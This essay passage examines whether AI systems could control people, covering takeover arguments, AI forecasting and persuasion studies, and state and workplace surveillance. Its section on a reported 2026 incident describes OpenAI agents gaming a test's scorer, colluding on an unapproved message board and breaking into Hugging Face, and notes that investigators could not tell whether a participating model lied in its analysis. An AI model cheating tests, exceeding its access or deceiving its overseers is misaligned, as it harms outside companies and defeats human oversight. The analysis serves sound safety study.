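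Elkus's counterexample is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, relied on spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and was badly wrong about whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term *friction* for the difficulties a plan meets in practice, and thinks other people are their greatest source. A machine would meet friction too. For example, Uber and Lyft drivers have banded together to trick the software that manages them into raising prices. Elkus also recalls that American health authorities, with all their experts and computers, could not get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

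Public resistance to masks is good evidence that people are hard to govern, which would make it harder for a machine to control them. But this is no reason for complacency, because the same resistance would hinder efforts to stop the machine. If officials can't get the public to wear masks, they may not be able to get rival companies and countries to switch off a profitable machine.

A plot may also need only a few people. Suppose a machine needs one insider and writes to 200 people, each with a 2% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%, even though nearly everyone refuses. But if each person also has a 2% chance of reporting the message, the chance of at least one report is also about 98%. Detection is therefore a serious obstacle to a plot that depends on contacting many people, provided that someone acts on the reports. It is less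 of an obstacle if suspicious messages are so common that nobody reads the reports.

Time matters for the same reason. A machine that needs years to acquire money and allies has to avoid suspicion for years, and people can change their defences meanwhile. Alexander expects that within two to ten years AI systems will start improving themselves in a loop that quickly makes such obstacles irrelevant. Grace replies that feedback loops can be slow, and that technology has long helped to improve technology. She thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking the machines can do in total. They probably can't take over the world if it amounts to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably can if it amounts to a million human civilisations.

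A large company pursues goals, can do things that no individual could, and benefits from having more money and influence. Grace observes that the argument for G5 would apply to companies almost word for word, yet companies have not taken control of the world. One reason seems to be that companies consist of people, who may refuse orders or call the police. If so, the danger from machines depends on how much they need human staff as well as on how intelligent they are.

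Defenders will also have machines. Elkus expects a would-be ruler to face people whose software is as deceptive as its own, and Grace imagines superhuman prosecutors facing superhuman defence lawyers, which leaves things as they were. This balance depends on the defenders' machines being on their side. Alexander compares the problem to espionage, where an agency must worry that its employees are working for the enemy, rather than to spam filtering, where nobody has to worry that the filter is plotting with the spammers. If all the leading systems are trained in similar ways, they might share a fault or cooperate with each other, and having many of them would then give little protection.

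### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents looked for ways to cheat and to trick the automated scoring system, and that the attack became part of this effort. According to independent investigators cited in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think about how*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them eventually took part in the attack.

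This is good evidence for the modest version of G3. Nobody had told the agents to want access to other people's computers, and there is no sign that they wanted it for its own sake, but it was useful for scoring well on a test. The agents intruded into Hugging Face's systems even though, as LeCun and Pinker could correctly say, no urge to dominate was involved.

The incident also fits Grace's view that power comes from cooperation. The agents divided up the work and shared what they learned, and some described themselves as sacrificing their own results for the group. David Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called them "a complex mini-society of AIs". If people owe their advantage over chimpanzees to culture, this cooperation is more worrying than another high score on a mathematics test.

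Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with incidents of six months earlier. There is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. The agents gained access to computers, but no person was obeying them. They did affect what people did, since staff had to deal with the break-in and OpenAI slowed some of its research, but they neither set limits on those people's actions nor enforced any. They had none of the force or authority that lasting control requires, and they ran on machines that OpenAI could switch off.

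The agents' lack of control over people is weak evidence that they couldn't have gained any, because they don't seem to have tried. OpenAI also took until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, which its technical report dates to 11–13 July. A week is a very long time for agents that can exchange thousands of messages in a day, though not for a criminal investigation.

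The investigation illustrates the problem with relying on friendly machines. METR's three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected a lie. They had no strong reason to suspect sabotage, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, expects to have more reason in future.

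### Control without wisdom

The agents were clever but showed very little wisdom. Attacking an outside company to do better on a test was a terrible choice by any sensible standard, but the attack still succeeded. Bad aims don't stop people from gaining control either, as many cruel rulers in history have shown.

Poor judgement about facts is more of a handicap. Someone who doesn't know the limits of his own knowledge will fail to see dangers, as Putin did in Ukraine. Putin stayed in power despite that enormous mistake because he already had an army, a police force and officials who were used to obeying him. A machine that started with nothing would have less room for error, so it would probably need better judgement to gain control than an established ruler needs to keep it.

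Running many copies might partly make up for a machine's poor understanding of people. A human conspirator who misjudges a guard goes to prison, but a thousand copies of a machine can try a thousand approaches, fail with most of them and repeat whichever one works, even if no copy understands the guard. This works best when failures have few consequences and nobody connects them, as with guessing passwords. It works much less well on people who talk to each other.

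Competition might also lead company owners to hand control to machines, as in *The Silent Consensus*. Such a machine would need to do the work well and reliably enough to keep the owners' confidence, but it would not need to be able to judge whether the work was worth doing, because each owner could assume that someone else had considered that.

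## How well machines predict and persuade people

If a company's owners put a machine in charge, it starts with their authority. Without such an appointment, a machine would have to influence people in some other way. Computation could help it fairly directly to predict what people will do and to persuade them to do something else.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They argued that chance plays such a large part in both tasks that even an ideal forecaster or persuader would often fail, and that trained people already perform nearly as well as that ideal.

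The exact wording matters, because a chatbot can change someone's opinion about planning law without getting them to do anything, let alone anything against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also said they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probability estimates and limited patience.

### One person's life

The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported in 2020, is the best-known test of how well computers can predict individual lives. It used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 facts about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six things about the family when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been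 evicted. The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half the families to train their models on, and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

The score was R-squared, which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. If guessing the average is typically off by 0.7 of a point for a child's grades, the best model would be off by about 0.63. A simple formula using four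 facts about each family did nearly as well as the best entries.

In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others published a follow-up based on long interviews with 40 of the families. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The challenge came before today's language models and used mostly survey answers. A machine that could read a family's messages every day would have much more information about them, but it still couldn't predict in August that a father would lose his job in October because his employer's biggest customer had gone bankrupt.

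### Predicting groups

Governing people or selling them things often requires predicting only what a group will do. An insurer can't tell which drivers will crash this year but can estimate how many will, because individual surprises largely cancel out across a hundred thousand drivers. Dubarle's governing machine relied on such regularities.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well language models predict groups. They combined 20 sets of data on how people had answered questions about moral dilemmas, economic choices, their own personalities and other matters. Each of 45 models had to predict what share of a group had chosen each answer. In its simplest form, the score is

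100 × (1 − model's error / error from assuming equal shares).

Suppose 80% of a group would divert a runaway train to save lives and 20% would not. Someone who assumes an even split misses by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% misses by 18 points, an error 40% smaller, so it scores 40.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than assuming equal shares. Larger models did better, so newer models may well score higher. Extra reasoning before answering did not help, although it helps a great deal in mathematics.

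The further training that turns a model into a chatbot improved its predictions where most people agreed and made them worse where opinion was divided. The models were also worst at predicting religious and ideological groups. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use them in politics, which is largely about questions that divide such groups. The benchmark also consists of answers to multiple-choice questions, and many people who say they would divert the train would probably freeze if they faced the choice.

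### Forecasting tournaments

Machines have improved much faster at forecasting public events. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether an EU country will restrict the building of data centres by September. The events have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, rejects several early claims that machines had matched the best humans, because researchers had tested the machines on past events.

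Researchers usually compare machine forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of language models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5.

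By July 2026 several systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the estimates of several models. The institute thought the results supported a tie more strongly than a win for the machines. The comparison was also indirect, because the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024 and the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions.

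Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the superforecasters in the test had worked largely alone and had rarely updated their forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* cites evidence that teams do better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in making this objection, but it is a good one, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

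Good Judgment also suspected the machines of copying prediction markets. For some questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that had clearly beaten the market price. The superforecasters' median forecast hadn't clearly beaten it either, so the result reflects a weakness of the test and is no evidence that people forecast better.

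The complaint about teams doesn't apply to Metaculus's own contests, which put a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on the same new questions. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

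The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future and written the month before by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such cups to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

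The same forecaster once thought machines would lose because they have worse judgement than people who have lived a life. He now thinks people often use judgement because they don't have time for a proper analysis. A machine has time to do one. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian official documents, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If he is right, a machine can forecast well by doing a lot of ordinary research, without special insight into people.

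### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held so far. oliviahelens lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are already false or soon will be. For forecasting, "already" is premature, because the best bots have only matched a good human team. We would expect a tie if people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, but machines on their way past the human level would also tie with people for a while.

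Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on how much better than the best humans machines could become at forecasting. Daniel Reeves thinks there is little room for improvement. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander answers that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so their results are a poor guide to how predictable the rest of the world is. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that machines will far outperform the best humans. Another year or two of forecasting tournaments should provide much better evidence than either argument.

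Control also depends on conditional forecasts. A ruler deciding whether to raise a tax, for example, has to compare what people will do if she raises it with what they will do if she doesn't. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in late 2026 thought machines had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

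Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a ruler. Unemployment may well be higher in years when the central bank cuts interest rates, but mainly because central banks cut rates during recessions. A ruler who took the forecast as advice would keep rates high and make the recession worse. To control people, a machine has to predict the effects of its own actions, and winning the Metaculus Cup is only weak evidence that it can.

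### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers can study persuasion more directly by randomly assigning people to different conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement, and the researchers compared the ratings of those who had talked to a persuasive model with the ratings of those who had not.

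Tailoring arguments to each person made little difference, although many people had feared that large models would persuade this way. A model's size mattered less than how developers trained and instructed it. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased the effect by up to 27%. The best strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Kobi Hackenburg, who led the work, as saying that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive commercial ones. This counts somewhat against argument B, from computational power to control, because a group with modest computers could have a machine nearly as persuasive as that of a group with enormous ones.

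The most persuasive combination moved people's agreement by about 16 percentage points on average, and by about 26 among those who initially disagreed. In the conversations the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims by the models and found that the methods which increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. This is presumably because a model made to produce as many factual claims as possible runs out of true ones. In the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

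People's opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Champions and canvassers

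None of this establishes that machines persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants exchanged messages about a British policy question for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the other party was a person or a machine. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

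The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy questions and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers, who worked for a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points for the machines |
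|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They did only slightly better afterwards, and the difference could easily have been chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the machines' average.

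But the AIs lost their whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made the AIs' messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while an AI's message without those limits averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once.

The most likely explanation is that a fast writer can make more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for most of the differences in persuasive effect, with an R-squared of 0.89. Group averages are far easier to predict than individual responses, so this score does not mean that anyone could predict how a particular participant would respond. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, similarly found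 that in a sample of 200 arguments on Reddit, the replies that changed someone's mind were 56% longer on average than those that did not.

Counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well, with an R-squared of 0.75. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up, as Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, which means accuracy depends mostly on who builds and deploys the machine.

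These results weaken the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, a machine could not have beaten world champions by 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected speed to matter in few real tasks, but it seems to matter a great deal in this one. They could reply that the machine had more stamina than the debaters but no better grasp of what to say, which is close to the allowance they made for limited patience. That reply fits the experiment that limited the machine's speed, but a campaign would have no reason to impose such a limit.

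The prediction itself is harder to refute, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, but in the fourth experiment participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, they gave 21 pence more on average than people who had talked about something else, while the professional canvassers raised the average by less than 7 pence. The money was real, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to earlier tests in which people could give up £20 for charity, since people often do that voluntarily. An experiment testing whether machines are better than trained swindlers at taking people's savings would settle the matter, but nobody could run it ethically.

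Swindlers also show why the prediction is only partly reassuring, even if it is true. They already get people to act against their own interests, often by exchanging friendly messages with them for months, but each swindler can manage only so many victims. A machine no more talented than an average swindler could write to a million people at once.

### From opinions to conduct

The donations are easy to restate in Dahl's measure, which subtracts the probability that someone acts without an appeal from the probability that they act with one. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the machine than after talking to a canvasser. The probability of giving without any appeal is the same in both subtractions, so it cancels out:

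*M*<sub>machine</sub> − *M*<sub>canvasser</sub> = *P*(gives | machine asks) − *P*(gives | canvasser asks) = 0.06.

If a machine and a canvasser each approached a hundred people like these, the machine would get about six more donors on average. That would be valuable to a charity, but it is very far from controlling people.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among the policy participants who answered, the machines' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the machine nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

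The experiments also had an attentive audience, which is usually the hardest thing for a persuader to get. Participants had signed up for paid research and stayed for a quarter of an hour. Outside an experiment, a stranger who receives an unsolicited 294-word message about rent control will probably delete it. A machine also has to get past the spam filters and identity checks of the service it uses to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies much more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more.

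Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. If two campaigns use equally persuasive machines on the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. The companies that supply the machines could then have more influence than either campaign, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Participants were also talking to strangers. A machine that is more persuasive than a stranger may still be less persuasive than a sister whose advice has been right before.

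Distrust might also protect people, but there is little evidence yet that it does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. And people who would ignore a stranger's message may open a chatbot themselves, as hundreds of millions do every week. Nobody has established whether the effects of many conversations over a year would add up or would wear off, as the effect of a single conversation does.

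### Close contests

Even a small persuasive effect can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 269 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. A chatbot that could persuade 2% of the Bush voters it talked to would have needed about 13,500 conversations to switch that many. A machine could hold that many conversations in an afternoon if people were willing to talk to it.

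If Gore's campaign had used a chatbot in 2000, Bush's presumably would have too. Nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, and a campaign that spread the same conversations evenly across the country would have moved only a few votes in each state. Better prediction would make persuasion more valuable, because a campaign that could tell which state would be decisive could use all its chatbots there.

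If a machine tipped an election by changing a few hundred people's votes, it would have no control over those voters the next day. But the winner would have an army, a tax office and the right to appoint judges, because electoral rules give the whole office to whoever comes first.

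## How states and firms use computers to control people

Whoever wins an election takes control of police files and benefit records as well as the army. Argument C is that controlling people does not require a wise or independent machine, and it depends on what governments and employers already do with such records.

### A police platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking peoples. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), the government has subjected 13 million of them to heightened repression in what it calls a campaign against violent terrorism. Police there rely on a central computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Officials send it information and receive its instructions through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had a Berlin security company take it apart to see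 how it worked.

Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* lists what officials had to enter about each person, including height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, bank account, relatives and religious activities. The central system also received data from street cameras, checkpoints and devices that recognise nearby phones, and it tracked electricity use and parcel deliveries. The authorities collected much of the information in person, and from 2014 they sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit people at home.

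The calculation appears to have been simple. The system prompted an officer to investigate if someone drove a car registered to another person, used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "for too long" or left their registered area without permission. Officials were to treat people as suspicious if they avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door, or if they had any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may do more sophisticated analysis, but thought it less advanced than the authorities claimed.

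Officers then questioned the person or their relatives, often searched their phones, and reported whether they seemed suspicious. Police could detain people without giving them a lawyer or a trial. According to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

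This is control in the full sense, because the authorities set limits on where people went, whom they spoke to and how they worshipped, noticed many breaches, and had the force to punish them. They also controlled the officials who did the work. The app scored officials on their tasks and recorded where they were when they submitted information, and during the campaign the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. La Boétie thought a tyrant would fall if his helpers stopped serving him, but helpers can't stop as easily when software reports which of them are slacking.

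The computers seem to have made a real difference, though it is less clear how much. The Chinese Communist Party watched people closely long before it had computers, through workplaces, secret personal files and household registration. According to Human Rights Watch, these methods lost much of their force after 1979, when people began to move around the country for work. The platform let the authorities restore much of this control without stopping people from moving for work, because checkpoints could let most people through and stop those on a list. The computers did not make the authorities' work easy, and one official complained that his colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up with the system's demands.

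Later research points to similarly simple methods. In 2023 the same organisation described a police list of about 50,000 sound, picture and video files. Software reduced each file to a short code and checked phones for files with the same code, which did not require it to understand their content. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi, the regional capital, ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones and found matches on about 1,400 of them. More than half of the matching files appeared to be common religious material.

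No Chinese court, newspaper or election has stopped the surveillance. Officials announced at the end of 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but researchers have documented long prison sentences for many Uyghurs. The United States placed sanctions on Xinjiang's party secretary in 2020, and in 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects that conclusion.

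### Does facial recognition prevent protest?

In Xinjiang, the police platform arrived together with camps, checkpoints and many new police officers, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to isolate the effect of facial recognition across China. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for deals with 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 from police and other security agencies.

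They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time, and removed changes common to the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem mainly to have been reacting to it.

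Whether the purchases worked is a harder question. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so the places with the most facial recognition could also have the most protests even if it works well. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a given prefecture protest too, and the police cannot choose the weather. If facial recognition works, weather that favours protest should lead to less of it where the police already have more of the technology. Leaving out the adjustments for place, time and economic conditions, their equation was:

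*U* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*S* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*W* + *β*<sub>3</sub>(*W* × *S*).

*U* is the amount of unrest, *W* is the amount expected from the weather, and *S* is the amount of facial recognition that local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates were about 0.92 for *β*<sub>2</sub> and −0.23 for *β*<sub>3</sub>. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one-point rise in *W* raised unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, it raised unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less.

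Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run local governments might buy more technology and also have fewer protests for other reasons. Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the estimated effect was about twice as large as for facial recognition alone.

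On the basic estimate, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The reports of unrest come from news about China, which censors its press, although Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. Police departments that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have become harsher in ways that the contracts do not record. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

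Even so, this is better evidence than most that machines add to control, because it estimates what would have happened without them. It also helps explain how they do so. A camera can only identify a protester, but that may lead to a visit from the police, and other people may stay at home because they expect one too. Security agencies hired fewer police in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some of the officers who watched people, but not those who made arrests.

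The firms benefited as well. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these products were for ordinary commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending prompted by a protest in one Chinese city could therefore help fund a product that a foreign police force later buys.

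### Robodebt

China has no independent courts to stop the government from misusing its records. Australia has such courts, but they took four years to stop Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found in its July 2023 report that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

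The welfare agency already had the fortnightly earnings that people had reported while on benefits. The tax office gave it their total income for the year. If the two did not seem to match, the agency asked the person to explain. When people did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years before, the system often divided their yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

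Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other thirteen fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The system divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the thirteen fortnights. She gets a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

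Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare staff usually checked suspected overpayments with the employer, and had time for about 20,000 reviews a year. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending out about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. The agency took repayments out of people's benefits and tax refunds, and passed some debts to private collectors. In 2021 the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

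People inside the government could have stopped the scheme much earlier. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled against the method in several individual cases. An appeal would have led to a more public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. It gave in only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. It later promised refunds and paid A$112 million in compensation.

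The software could divide by 26, but deciding whether the result meant anything required judgement. The old procedure had at least involved someone who could notice that the student had lost her job and make the kind of correction that Aristotle called equity. Ministers and senior officials, not the software, removed that person from the process to save money, and then ignored the people who told them what was going wrong.

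In a similar scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefit system. Many had to pay back everything they had received because of small errors in their paperwork. The authority chose whose claims to check using a more complicated calculation, a model that had learned from earlier cases and gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. After journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter for years, a parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. The government resigned the next month.

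### Software as a supervisor

Employers can watch people more closely than a welfare office can, since people are at work for eight hours a day. In Amazon's warehouses, workers scan each item as they store it or pick it for an order. Software uses the times of the scans to calculate how fast each person is working and how long they have stopped.

In 2019 the technology news site The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said that the company's computer system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse had lost their jobs for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system and that the company trained workers who were falling behind.

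The French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company 32 million euros in December 2023. It objected to two measures, one that recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and another that recorded longer pauses, because workers might have to account for each pause. A third measure recorded a mistake whenever a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon rejected the findings and said companies throughout the industry used such systems to keep their warehouses safe and efficient. In 2021, California had passed a law that required warehouse companies to tell workers their quotas and banned quotas that prevented them from using the toilet.

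More than a century ago, factory owners paid people to time workers with stopwatches. Software makes this cheap enough to do for every worker, all day. The control is narrower than in Xinjiang because it covers only working hours and workers may resign, though resigning is hard for someone who needs the wages to pay rent. It depends on the employer's right to dismiss people, so a stranger with the same tools would have no power over them.

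People may review a computer's decisions without having much effect on them. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber held most of the power, since it had written the program and decided how carefully its staff should check the results.

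Newer software can assess how workers treat customers. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, employees of a large fast-food chain must wear headsets that give them feedback on how friendly they are. The piece does not name the chain or give any figures.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

All these customers found someone willing to build what they wanted, but in 2026 one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, refused. It had sold its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms did not allow the department to use Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion.

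In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and required its contractors to stop using them in work for the department.

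The dispute was about who sets the limits, not about any surveillance programme known to exist. The department held that the law already sets them. But American law leaves room for a good deal of surveillance. In 2021, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not believe it needed a warrant to search the data for Americans' movements. Human analysts would have time to study only a few of the people in such a collection, but a language model could read and connect the records of nearly all of them. The limit once imposed by a shortage of staff would then have to come from the law or a contract.

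Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California called the first designation "unlawful retaliation". The judge blocked it permanently. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

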